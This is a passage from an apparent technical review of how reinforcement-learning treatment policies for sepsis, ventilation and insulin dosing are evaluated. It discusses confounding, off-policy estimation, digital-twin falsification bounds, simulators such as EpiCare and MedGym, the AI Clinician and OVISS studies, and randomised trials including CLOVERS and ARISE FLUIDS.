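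A second model, fitted to different patients, would probably expose the lucky estimate for the combination, since about six of another 25 patients who received it would die on average. But a second model from the same hospital would repeat the mistake about the 200 patients, because separate data do not remove a bias that all the records share. Testing the policy on another hospital's records is better, as long as the doctors there do not choose treatments for the same unrecorded reasons.

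### When care happens to match the advice

Many studies skip these estimators and test whether patients did better when their care resembled the policy's advice. A recent example is VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. It learned to recommend ventilator settings from recorded treatment and intensive-care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, discusses the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

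Using data from 3,002 adults, researchers developed VentPilot, which they then validated internally with data from 283 adults at Seoul National University Hospital and externally with data from 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually the days a patient is alive and off the ventilator within four weeks.

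No one had assigned these patients to care guided by VentPilot, and agreement with its advice may be more common in easier cases. The invented figures below show how large a difference this could produce even if the advice had no effect.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care matched the advice | 75 patients, 22 days | 25 patients, 12 days | 19.5 |
| Care did not match | 25 patients, 22 days | 75 patients, 12 days | 14.5 |

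The difference is 5.0 days, although matching the advice changed nothing for either type of patient. Weighting can remove the difference if the records show which cases were hard, but not if a doctor chose an unusual setting because of something the dataset captured poorly, the possibility Nonalgorithmic raises.

Recovery can also cause agreement. When a patient is nearly ready to breathe alone, doctors and software tend to choose similar low settings. A patient who gets better in two days spends much of that time in this easy phase, while one who stays on the ventilator for three weeks has many difficult hours when doctors and software can disagree. If a study averages agreement over the whole stay, patients who recover quickly will therefore tend to have higher averages.

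VentPilot also scored better than the clinicians in fitted Q evaluation. This separate analysis does not independently confirm the difference in ventilator-free days, because an unrecorded reason for choosing a setting could bias both results in the same direction. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation. In the meantime, they could repeat the comparison with a rule that has no special merit, such as always recommending the hospital's most common settings. If patients whose care matched that rule also had several more ventilator-free days, the original difference would be much weaker evidence for VentPilot.

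Earlier work has the same problem. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* reports that patients waking from general anaesthesia had worse outcomes the further clinicians' ventilation was from the model's. A patient who struggles to breathe on waking is likely to need unusual settings and to have a worse outcome, which could explain the association.

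Collecting data prospectively does not by itself show whether a policy would benefit patients. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the protocol for an international study, sets the primary endpoint as the share of time that clinicians' ventilator settings fall within the system's recommended ranges. This measure will show how far the advice departs from practice in new patients, which is useful for planning a trial. But a system could score well by imitating clinicians or recommending wide ranges.

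### Testing the dynamics model itself

A researcher can also test the model before using it to plan. The simplest improvement on a single average error is to report the model's errors over several time steps separately for each treatment. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) reports hourly doses for 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, and 86% of the hours involved no vasopressor. A model with an error of 0.4 in those hours and 0.8 in the rest would have an average error of 0.46, which hides the larger error in the hours with vasopressors, where a planner needs the model to be accurate. Patients on vasopressors are also harder to predict, so a fair test compares the model with a simple forecast, such as one that predicts no change, within each treatment group.

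Another test is to change only the treatment and check whether the prediction moves in the right direction. More insulin should lower predicted glucose, and more norepinephrine should usually raise predicted blood pressure. SepsisAgent's simulator, which predicts urine output erratically, would probably fail such a test. Because the test draws on pharmacology as well as the records, it can catch errors caused by confounding. However, it works only where the right direction is known, and nobody can say in advance whether another 500 mL of fluid should raise or lower our septic patient's chance of survival. A model can also pass the test while getting the size of the effect badly wrong.

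Randomised trials provide a stronger check. A researcher can simulate a trial's patients under both treatments and compare the predicted difference in mortality with the observed one. A trial of the treatment given to the 200 patients would show that it lowers mortality, while the uncorrected model predicts that it raises mortality by 15 percentage points. But trials are better at exposing large errors than at confirming small effects. With 1,000 patients per group and 25% mortality, the margin of error for the difference is about ±4 percentage points, so the result would be consistent with models that lead to different decisions about who should get the drug. Most trials also compare the average outcomes of two strategies, and a model that predicts these averages correctly may still be wrong about individual patients or about treatment sequences that the trial did not include.

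### Refuting a digital twin

A *digital twin* simulates how a particular person or system will respond to different actions. Cornish and colleagues call a twin *interventionally correct* if its outcomes have the same distribution as real outcomes would under every sequence of treatments. They show that past records, however many there are, can't establish that a twin is correct in this sense without further assumptions, such as no hidden confounding, though records can prove a twin wrong.

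For the 200 patients, 33 of the 100 who received treatment died. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 100 with treatment, but between 0 and 100 of them would have died. Mortality if doctors treated everyone must therefore lie between 33/200 and 133/200, or 16.5% and 66.5%. A twin that predicts 10% is wrong, whatever the records leave out. Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For an outcome Y that lies between y_lo and y_up, they are:

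lower bound = average of (Y for patients who followed the plan, y_lo for everyone else)

upper bound = average of (Y for patients who followed the plan, y_up for everyone else)

The gap between the bounds, as a share of the possible range, equals the share of patients who did not follow the plan, which is 50% in this example. For the policy with 80% agreement at each of 18 decisions, the gap is 98%, which makes the bounds almost useless. Cornish and colleagues narrow the gap by looking at groups of patients with particular measurements during treatment, in which doctors' next choices are often more predictable. They use each patient's measurements only up to the point where treatment departed from the plan, so the method requires only data that could have been recorded.

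They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The test covered the first four hours in intensive care, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor each hour. The researchers chose what to test using 5% of the patients and ran the tests on the other 95%. They generated 26,115 simulated courses and tested 1,442 hypotheses that Pulse's average for a group lay above a lower bound or below an upper bound. They rejected 85 of these (5.9%), using a method that kept the chance of one or more false rejections to at most 5%. A less strict method based on resampling rejected 281. The table shows some of the results for the strict method.

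| Quantity | Predictions tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 92 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 162 | 0 |

Pulse consistently predicted chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. These findings are useful to its developers but may be weak evidence about treatment effects. The version of Pulse in the study accepts a patient's own starting values for blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate, but starts blood chemistry and temperature at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that started at a default, so many of these errors may have been present before the first dose.

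The absence of rejections for mean arterial pressure also does not mean that Pulse predicts it well. The bounds may have been too wide to expose an error, and few recorded hours involved vasopressors. For the 200 patients, the uncorrected model predicts 33% mortality with treatment and 18% without. Both predictions lie within their bounds, which are 9% and 59% for mortality without treatment, so the method would not reject this model even though following its advice would lead to more deaths. The method is useful because its rejections are reliable, even if it misses many errors.

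Comparing a twin with patients who received the same treatment can hide the twin's errors or suggest errors that aren't there, because patients whose doctors chose that treatment may differ from everyone else. Cornish and colleagues show this for blood bicarbonate under two treatment plans. Pulse was closer to the recorded averages for one plan than for the other, yet the test rejected its prediction for the closer one in the first hour and rejected none for the other. The test assumes that future patients will respond as past ones did, so its results could become out of date if the patient population changes.

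Evaluations could also report bounds for each policy instead of a single score. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) discusses reporting intervals for actions that the data do not support. If the intervals for two policies overlap, the records may not be enough to determine which is better.

### Simulated patients with known outcomes

Researchers can test both policies and estimators on simulated patients, because they can run any policy and see what happens. Michael Oberst and David Sontag built a widely used sepsis simulator in 2019, with a few vital signs, diabetes, and a choice of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They used it to demonstrate a way of replaying a patient's course under another treatment. In their *Gumbel-max* model, the next state is the one with the highest value of

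log p(s′ | s, a) + g(s′)

where g is a random number for each possible next state. The analyst infers which random numbers fit the patient's actual course, then keeps them and changes the treatment. This picks out patients for whom the policy supposedly would have changed the outcome, and doctors can then review their charts.

The replay depends on an assumption that researchers cannot test with data. Suppose 70% of patients recover with fluid and 80% with norepinephrine, and one patient did not recover with fluid. The Gumbel-max model gives about a 33% chance that norepinephrine would have worked for this patient. If responses to the two treatments were unrelated, the chance would be 80%. Both assumptions fit these recovery rates.

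Luo's DTR-Bench includes this simulator, two cancer simulators and one for blood glucose. Common reinforcement learning algorithms performed inconsistently once the tests included noise, missing measurements and differences in how patients respond to drugs. In the glucose simulator, now-superseded language models sometimes matched or beat trained policies when the prompt included medical knowledge. These language models also confused units and recommended unsafe doses, so a good average score did not guarantee safety.

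Hargrave and colleagues introduced EpiCare in 2024. It uses invented diseases, and treatments change how a disease progresses and the chances of remission and of an adverse event. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which describes these effects, averages its results over eight versions of EpiCare, each with a different set of symptoms and treatment effects. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 16 treatments. Remission scores 64, an adverse event scores −64, and a penalty of 1 to 4 accounts for the cost of treatment.

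Hargrave and colleagues tested five offline algorithms and five off-policy estimators on simulated data. The algorithms could improve on standard care with large amounts of data, but not with the moderate or small datasets typical of healthcare. Several estimators common in medical papers performed poorly. This is strong evidence against relying on those estimators, because a method that fails on clean simulated data is unlikely to do better on hospital records.

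Other test beds start from real records. ICU-Sepsis is a small decision process estimated from MIMIC-III. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo) builds a ventilator simulator from the recorded outcomes of similar patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines physiological equations with a neural network, and covers sepsis and acute low blood pressure. Unlike ICU-Sepsis and EpiCare, it allows irregular decision times. It reports effects on organ failure separately from safety, which it measures by lactate in the sepsis task. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of decisions and the degree of personalisation materially affected performance, so a ranking of algorithms at fixed time steps may not hold when the timing changes.

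MedGym fits a separate model to each patient, using only that patient's record. If a patient never received a vasopressor, the simulated response to one comes from the built-in equations and the network's extrapolation. Wang and colleagues test whether shared policies work on simulated patients held out of training. But the held-out simulators are built with the same method from the same kind of records, so they may have the same errors about treatment as the training simulators.

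A benchmark built from records uses the fitted model as the truth, including any effects of hidden confounding. One built from the 200 patients without correcting for severity would rank withholding treatment first and the policy that saves the most lives last.

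## Learned sepsis policies compared with randomised trials

Learned policies for sepsis tend to favour less fluid, more vasopressor, and adding vasopressin to norepinephrine earlier. Randomised trials provide a check on these choices that does not depend on old records. Three trials published between 2023 and 2026 tested strategies of this kind, and none found that patients did better.

### The AI Clinician

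In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known learned policy for sepsis from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. They estimated its dynamics model by counting transitions between 750 clusters of similar patients under each of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They added two final states, death and discharge, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

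*Policy iteration* then found the best treatment for each state. It starts with any policy π and solves

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

for all states at once. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest value given those results, and repeats until nothing changes. In the earlier invented example, always giving norepinephrine in shock leads to a 70.6% chance of leaving intensive care alive. Giving fluid once and norepinephrine from then on raises this to 72.9%, so the algorithm switches to fluid. Always giving fluid leads to 76.2%. Trying norepinephrine once would lower that to 72.4%, so the algorithm stops.

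Because the clustering starts from random points, the researchers built 500 models and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit for its estimated value on held-out Boston patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated the policy's value there at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Ignoring discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, and including it would lower that figure. Actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that the policy would prevent at least half of the deaths. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites a similar estimate for such models, a fall in mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

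On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy, mostly at low doses. When the vasopressor dose differed from the recommendation, doctors had given less in 75% of cases. They had given more fluid than recommended about as often as they had given less. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, but the published comparison averaged the differences over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match.

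### The critics and the reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a warning sign in the AI Clinician paper's own results. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the clinicians' care.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The resulting policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below 65 for much of a 15-hour period. They blamed the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to patients whose care differed from the policy, including those who died despite aggressive treatment. They also criticised the four-hour steps and a reward that counts only survival.

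*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply from the AI Clinician's developers, explains that the score for giving no drugs comes only from patients who received none, who were the healthiest. It argues that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's high score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no drugs.

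This reply concedes the critics' main point, that the method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors. Its defence of the AI Clinician is also incomplete, because the bias could favour the AI Clinician without leading it to recommend no treatment. Patients who stay stable on a small dose of vasopressor are generally healthier than those who need a large one, and the AI Clinician mostly recommends small doses.

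Komorowski and colleagues' stronger objection was that the attempted reproduction used different data and a different model. It therefore shows how a policy of this kind can fail, but not that theirs did. They also defended using survival as the reward, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output have sometimes worsened survival in trials.

To show that the model fits the data, the researchers simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. But a model built by counting transitions between states reproduces the average mortality of its own records almost automatically. Simulated patients leave each state in the same proportions as recorded patients did, so if they start from the same mix of states, the mortality rates must agree. The match would be just as close if the 750 states left out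 everything that determines how patients respond to treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They counted treatment as withdrawn if a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours. This rule removes many deliberate withdrawals, but because it applies only to patients who died, it also removes any whose doctors stopped vasopressors too early. That could make stopping look safer than it is, a problem neither side discussed in this exchange.

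*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, reported similar problems months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. The learned policies it described tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose options that doctors had rarely tried.

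The same paper showed that the learned policy depends heavily on the clustering. With 100 clusters, the researchers repeated the analysis, changing only the random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. The model's estimate of its policy's value was also impossibly high, since it implied no deaths and much shorter stays.

*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* (2020) found that a neural network method was similarly sensitive, including to the random seed. A doctor has little reason to follow a recommendation that would probably change if someone retrained the policy. This instability does not prove that every version of the policy is bad, because several treatments may be about equally good.

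Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) reported in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an evaluation on 3,855 sepsis patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. They concluded that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The AI Clinician's developers accepted that their system needed prospective testing and described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They also acknowledged that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

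### A neural model, and advice at the bedside

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) replaced the clusters with a neural network that uses the current and three previous states and treatments to predict how a patient's measurements will change over the next four hours. A recurrent network had a lower average error (0.122 against 0.171), but they rejected it because its predictions were poor early in a stay, when many treatment decisions matter most.

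They first trained a policy to imitate clinicians, then improved it through small updates on simulated courses of 10 steps (40 hours). The model was less accurate for patients with very low or very high SOFA scores, so they also tested policies that left those patients to clinicians. The table shows two estimates of each policy's value. The clinicians' actual average return was 9.90.

| Mild illness | Moderate illness | Severe illness | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
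|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Clinicians | Learned | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Learned | Clinicians | Learned | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.9 |

The best result came from using the learned policy only for moderate illness and sensibly deferring to doctors otherwise. Using it only for mild and severe illness caused a large loss, which suggests that the model's weaknesses in those cases harm the policy. However, Raghu and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and a third estimator scored all five policies almost the same (9.33 to 9.36). The best policy also leaves the sickest patients, who have the most to gain from better treatment, to their doctors.

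Researchers have since studied how clinicians use such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes an interface for clinicians built around the AI Clinician, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines less direct effects on their decisions. If advice about vasopressors also changes how much fluid a doctor gives, the rate at which doctors accept the advice is a poor measure of its effect. *Shadow-mode* tests, in which staff do not see the software's recommendations for current patients, are safer. They can expose missing data and absurd doses, but cannot show whether the advice helps, because every patient still receives usual care.

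### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Our septic patient has received norepinephrine for several hours and his lactate is still high. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if norepinephrine alone does not maintain his blood pressure, but they do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule. The study trained its policy on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 others.

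OVISS used fitted Q-iteration, according to The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*. This method is model-free, so OVISS did not use a transition model. Each hour, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin. The method did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in similar patients.

The resulting rule would have used the drug far more widely than clinicians did, as the table shows. All figures except those in the first row are medians at the time of starting the drug.

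| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs from clinicians mainly in how many patients would get the drug. Its median start is only an hour earlier, and in the Boston data it would have started the drug an hour later than clinicians did.

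The doctors never saw the rule, but hours in which their care happened to match it were associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded changes in each patient's condition, but not for the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

The paper calculates that a hidden confounder could explain the result if it were associated with both survival and adherence to the rule, each by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to include no effect. Both thresholds are low. Among the 200 patients with identical records, hidden severity made treatment four times as likely. The paper also gets the direction of confounding wrong. It describes a confounder that raises both adherence to the rule and mortality, which would make the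 rule look worse than it is.

The reward may have favoured vasopressin. It gave one point when the norepinephrine dose fell and three points when the SOFA score fell. The original SOFA score counts the norepinephrine dose but not vasopressin, so replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can lower the score even if the patient is no better.

The Bottom Line also objects to the survival terms. The reward gave one point per hour alive and deducted 20 for death, so before discounting, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the smaller rewards, the patient who died would score slightly higher (22.8 against 21.4).

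Having only one treatment to choose from could also explain some of the 87%. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a policy that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give. The excess disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors.

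The association with mortality was also sensitive to modelling choices, and was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, changed the weights in the reward, or lowered the discount factor to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.79 to 1.11).

The study also tested a rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, as a comparison that should show no effect, and found an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This is hard to interpret, because if early vasopressin saves lives, that rule should have looked beneficial. Either a difference of a few hours and a minority of patients matters enormously, or the odds ratio of 0.81 reflects something other than the drug.

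*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to withhold vasopressin until norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Following the protocol was associated with lower mortality (30.6% compared with 52.6%), yet at least half of the vasopressin starts that OVISS recommends would be too early under it.

The reported numbers imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never reached the threshold, so their doctors complied because the patients were less ill. The difference persisted after adjustment for recorded severity (odds ratio 2.27 for not following the protocol, interval 1.08 to 4.85), although de Nadal warns that confounding may remain. When two conflicting rules both appear to save lives, a likely explanation is that rules are easier to follow in patients who are doing well.

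### The trials

CLOVERS (Shapiro et al., 2023) enrolled 1,563 American patients whose blood pressure was still low after initial fluid. The trial randomly assigned them to restricted fluid with earlier vasopressors, or to more fluid with vasopressors only if needed. The restricted group received about 2.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours.

ARISE FLUIDS (2026) addressed a similar question in Australia and New Zealand. It enrolled 1,000 patients who still had low blood pressure after a litre of fluid (Morgenstern, 2026, *ARISE FLUIDS*). By 24 hours, the vasopressor group had received 1,140 mL of fluid and 87% of its patients had received vasopressors, compared with 2,248 mL and 68% in the fluid group. The main outcome was days alive and out of hospital, which Critical Care Reviews describes as patient-centred.

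The third trial, published in *JAMA* in November 2026, tested earlier vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that it improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The matching registry entry is for a trial led by Intermountain Health in Utah. Syfrah's (2024) copy of the entry describes a design in which whole hospitals alternated monthly between two strategies, in random order. Another copy, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants.

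| Trial | Strategies compared | Patients | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVERS | Less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid | 1,563 | Death before discharge home by day 90: 14.0% or 14.9% (difference −0.9 points, 95% interval −4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS | Less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid | 1,000 | Median of 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90 in both groups |
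| Intermountain | Lower or higher threshold for starting vasopressin | 2,050 (registry) | No improvement in mortality or other outcomes with earlier use |

In ARISE FLUIDS, mortality was slightly higher in the vasopressor group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Fluid in the lungs was more common in the fluid group (5% versus 1%), so restricting fluid may have some benefit even if it does not save lives.

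### What the trials say about the learned policies

A trial of one fixed strategy does not test a policy that varies treatment between patients. Suppose early vasopressin prevents 4 deaths per 100 in half of patients and causes 4 per 100 in the other half. A trial of giving it to everyone would find no average difference in mortality. A policy that could identify the patients it helps, and give it only to them, would prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients overall.

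This defence works less well for a policy that recommends the same thing for almost everyone. If OVISS's odds ratio were the effect of following the rule, and applied to the whole stay, the rule would lower mortality from 40% to about 35%, or 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Under the rule, 87 of those 100 would receive vasopressin. If giving it early to all 100 made no difference to total mortality, it would have to cause 5 extra deaths among the other 13. A drug in common use is very unlikely to be that dangerous for such a large group without anyone noticing.

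The actual trial is a less precise test than this calculation suggests. It compared two thresholds, so some patients would have received the same treatment under either strategy. With 2,050 patients and 40% mortality, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, and it widens further because the trial randomised hospitals rather than individual patients. If the strategies changed treatment for only half of the patients, a 5-point benefit would shrink to 2.5 points, and the trial could miss it. The result is evidence against a large average benefit from earlier vasopressin, but a modest benefit remains possible.

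The fluid trials are a weaker test of the AI Clinician, which sometimes recommended more fluid and sometimes less. Its advice also covered up to three days of intensive care and included patients without shock, while the trials enrolled patients early in their illness. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors had already tailored some treatment before randomisation by excluding patients who clearly needed more fluid or had conditions that made it risky. Morgenstern notes that the results therefore apply only to patients for whom the right choice was uncertain.

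The AI Clinician's estimated value implies a fall in mortality of more than 8 percentage points, but the confidence interval in the CLOVERS trial extends only to a fall of 4.4 points. A general shift towards less fluid and more vasopressor is therefore unlikely to produce most of the estimated benefit. Either the benefit comes from matching doses to individual patients, which no trial has tested, or the estimate is wrong. An error is more likely, because the same method ranked giving no drugs above clinicians' care.

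### What a decisive trial would randomise

A trial that compared a learned policy with usual care would show whether the policy helps, but not why. Patients might do better because doctors use more vasopressin overall, or because the software prompts doctors to check on them more often. To find out whether tailoring advice to each patient adds anything, a trial needs a third group whose doctors receive equally frequent prompts from a simple fixed rule. The rule should lead to about as much treatment overall as the learned policy.

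The most informative patients are those for whom the learned policy and the fixed rule disagree. Suppose 30% of these patients die under the fixed rule and 27% under the learned policy. A trial limited to them would need about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial instead enrolled everyone, and only a quarter of patients received different advice, the overall difference would be 0.75 percentage points and each group would need about 58,000 patients.

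A trial should randomly assign a policy for the patient's whole stay, because randomising a single decision would test only that decision. Randomising patients within one unit is more efficient, but doctors may apply what they learn from the software to patients in the other groups. Randomising whole units avoids most of this but requires more patients. The trial should also use a fixed version of the software and record when doctors override it and why.

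Parts of such a trial already exist. The Intermountain trial shows that hospitals can alternate between strategies. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which decision-support software prompts the choice between early and standard timing. The pilot doesn't test a learned policy, but the same kind of prompt could deliver advice for individual patients.

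### Reviews of the wider evidence

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten randomised trials found in a search up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other decision-support software. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol or how early they recognised that a patient was getting worse.

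Two of the ten trials, one of a sepsis prediction model and one of an early-warning system, reported lower mortality. These results are encouraging for software that alerts staff to patients who need attention, but they are not evidence that software can choose the right dose. Munoz and colleagues found that most of the trials showed no consistent effect on patients' outcomes, and that reports often omitted the software version and how staff interacted with it.

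In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 articles and conference papers on reinforcement learning published up to March 2022. Thirty described prototypes or models and six were validation studies. None showed that the technology had improved patients' outcomes. Every study reported that its policy outperformed clinicians on retrospective data, but Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all of them, mainly because of how they evaluated their policies.

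## Controllers that already treat patients

Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes use a model of the patient to change the dose every few minutes, without a doctor approving each change. Randomised trials show that they improve glucose control, while no learned sepsis policy has comparable evidence. Similar controllers exist for anaemia, anaesthesia and ventilation, although many use physiological equations instead of a model learned from records. Fan and colleagues count only learned models as medical world models, so their definition excludes most insulin controllers, which have far stronger clinical evidence than the models it includes.

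### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

An automated system consists of a pump, a control algorithm and a sensor under the skin that typically reads glucose every five minutes. Many systems use model predictive control with physiological equations like those given earlier for glucose and insulin. A typical controller looks for the future doses u that minimise

Σ (Ĝ − G*)² + λ Σ (u − u_b)², with u ≥ 0

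Here Ĝ is the predicted glucose at each future step, G* is the target, and u_b is the person's preset background dose. A larger λ keeps doses closer to u_b.

Control-IQ, a widely used system that Tandem Diabetes Care developed from work at the University of Virginia, aims for a range instead of a single target. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces background insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 mg/dL (the zero-risk point of the glucose risk function) and stops it if the prediction is below 70. It increases background insulin if the prediction is above 160, and above 180 it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes* classes the algorithm as adaptive model predictive control.

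Several safety layers reduce the harm from a bad prediction. The most important is a limit on active insulin, which the pump has delivered but which has not yet taken effect. If a woman's glucose is 240 mg/dL and each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40, the pump delivers 3.25 units to bring it to 110. An hour later, a quarter of the insulin has acted and her glucose is 207.5. Getting from there to 110 takes 2.44 units, which is the amount still active, so a controller that subtracts active insulin gives no more. If it ignored the active insulin, it would give another 2.44 units, enough to lower her glucose to 12.5 mg/dL, which could kill her.

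Stopping insulin before a predicted low is another safeguard, but it can't remove insulin already in the body. If the sensor signal is lost for long enough, the pump returns to its preset rates. Pumps use this fallback regularly. In the 12-day trial reported in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy*, the automated system worked 90.2% of the time, leaving about 2.4 hours a day without it.

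### What the simulator is allowed to replace

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Developers can use it to justify a first study in people, but they still need human trials to show that a device is safe and effective.

The simulator is more trustworthy than a sepsis model fitted to hospital records, because much of its physiology comes from experiments. Researchers gave volunteers meals containing labelled glucose and tracked where it went. Developers can also simulate faults that would be too dangerous to test on people, such as a sensor that reads 100 mg/dL too high. But a controller built on similar equations may do well in the simulator partly because the two share the same simplifications. This is a milder version of the problem with testing a policy in the model used to develop it.

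### Results in people with diabetes

Most trials report *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the 12-day trial, 36 adults used two systems at home: a predictive controller, and a pump and glucose sensor without automated dosing. With the controller, median time in range rose from 61% to 69%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. The drop in time below 70 matters because a controller could increase time in range by giving more insulin and causing more lows.

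*Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence* reports that, after six months in a multicentre randomised trial, Control-IQ users spent 11 percentage points more of their time in the target glucose range than the control group. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 65 trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated systems increased time in range by 11.74 points, or nearly three hours a day. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people and found a gain of 22 points (95% interval 17 to 27). Its abstract also reports that time with high glucose fell by 21.04 points, but the interval given, 6.23 to 15.84, does not contain that estimate and is probably a misprint.

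The evidence is less clear on which product is best. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* ranks the MiniMed 780G first, Control-IQ second and DBLG1 last of five systems. But it reports a larger gain over injections without a sensor for DBLG1 (10.69 points) than for Control-IQ (5.1 points), which doesn't fit that ranking. The figures would fit if they were the 780G's lead over each system.

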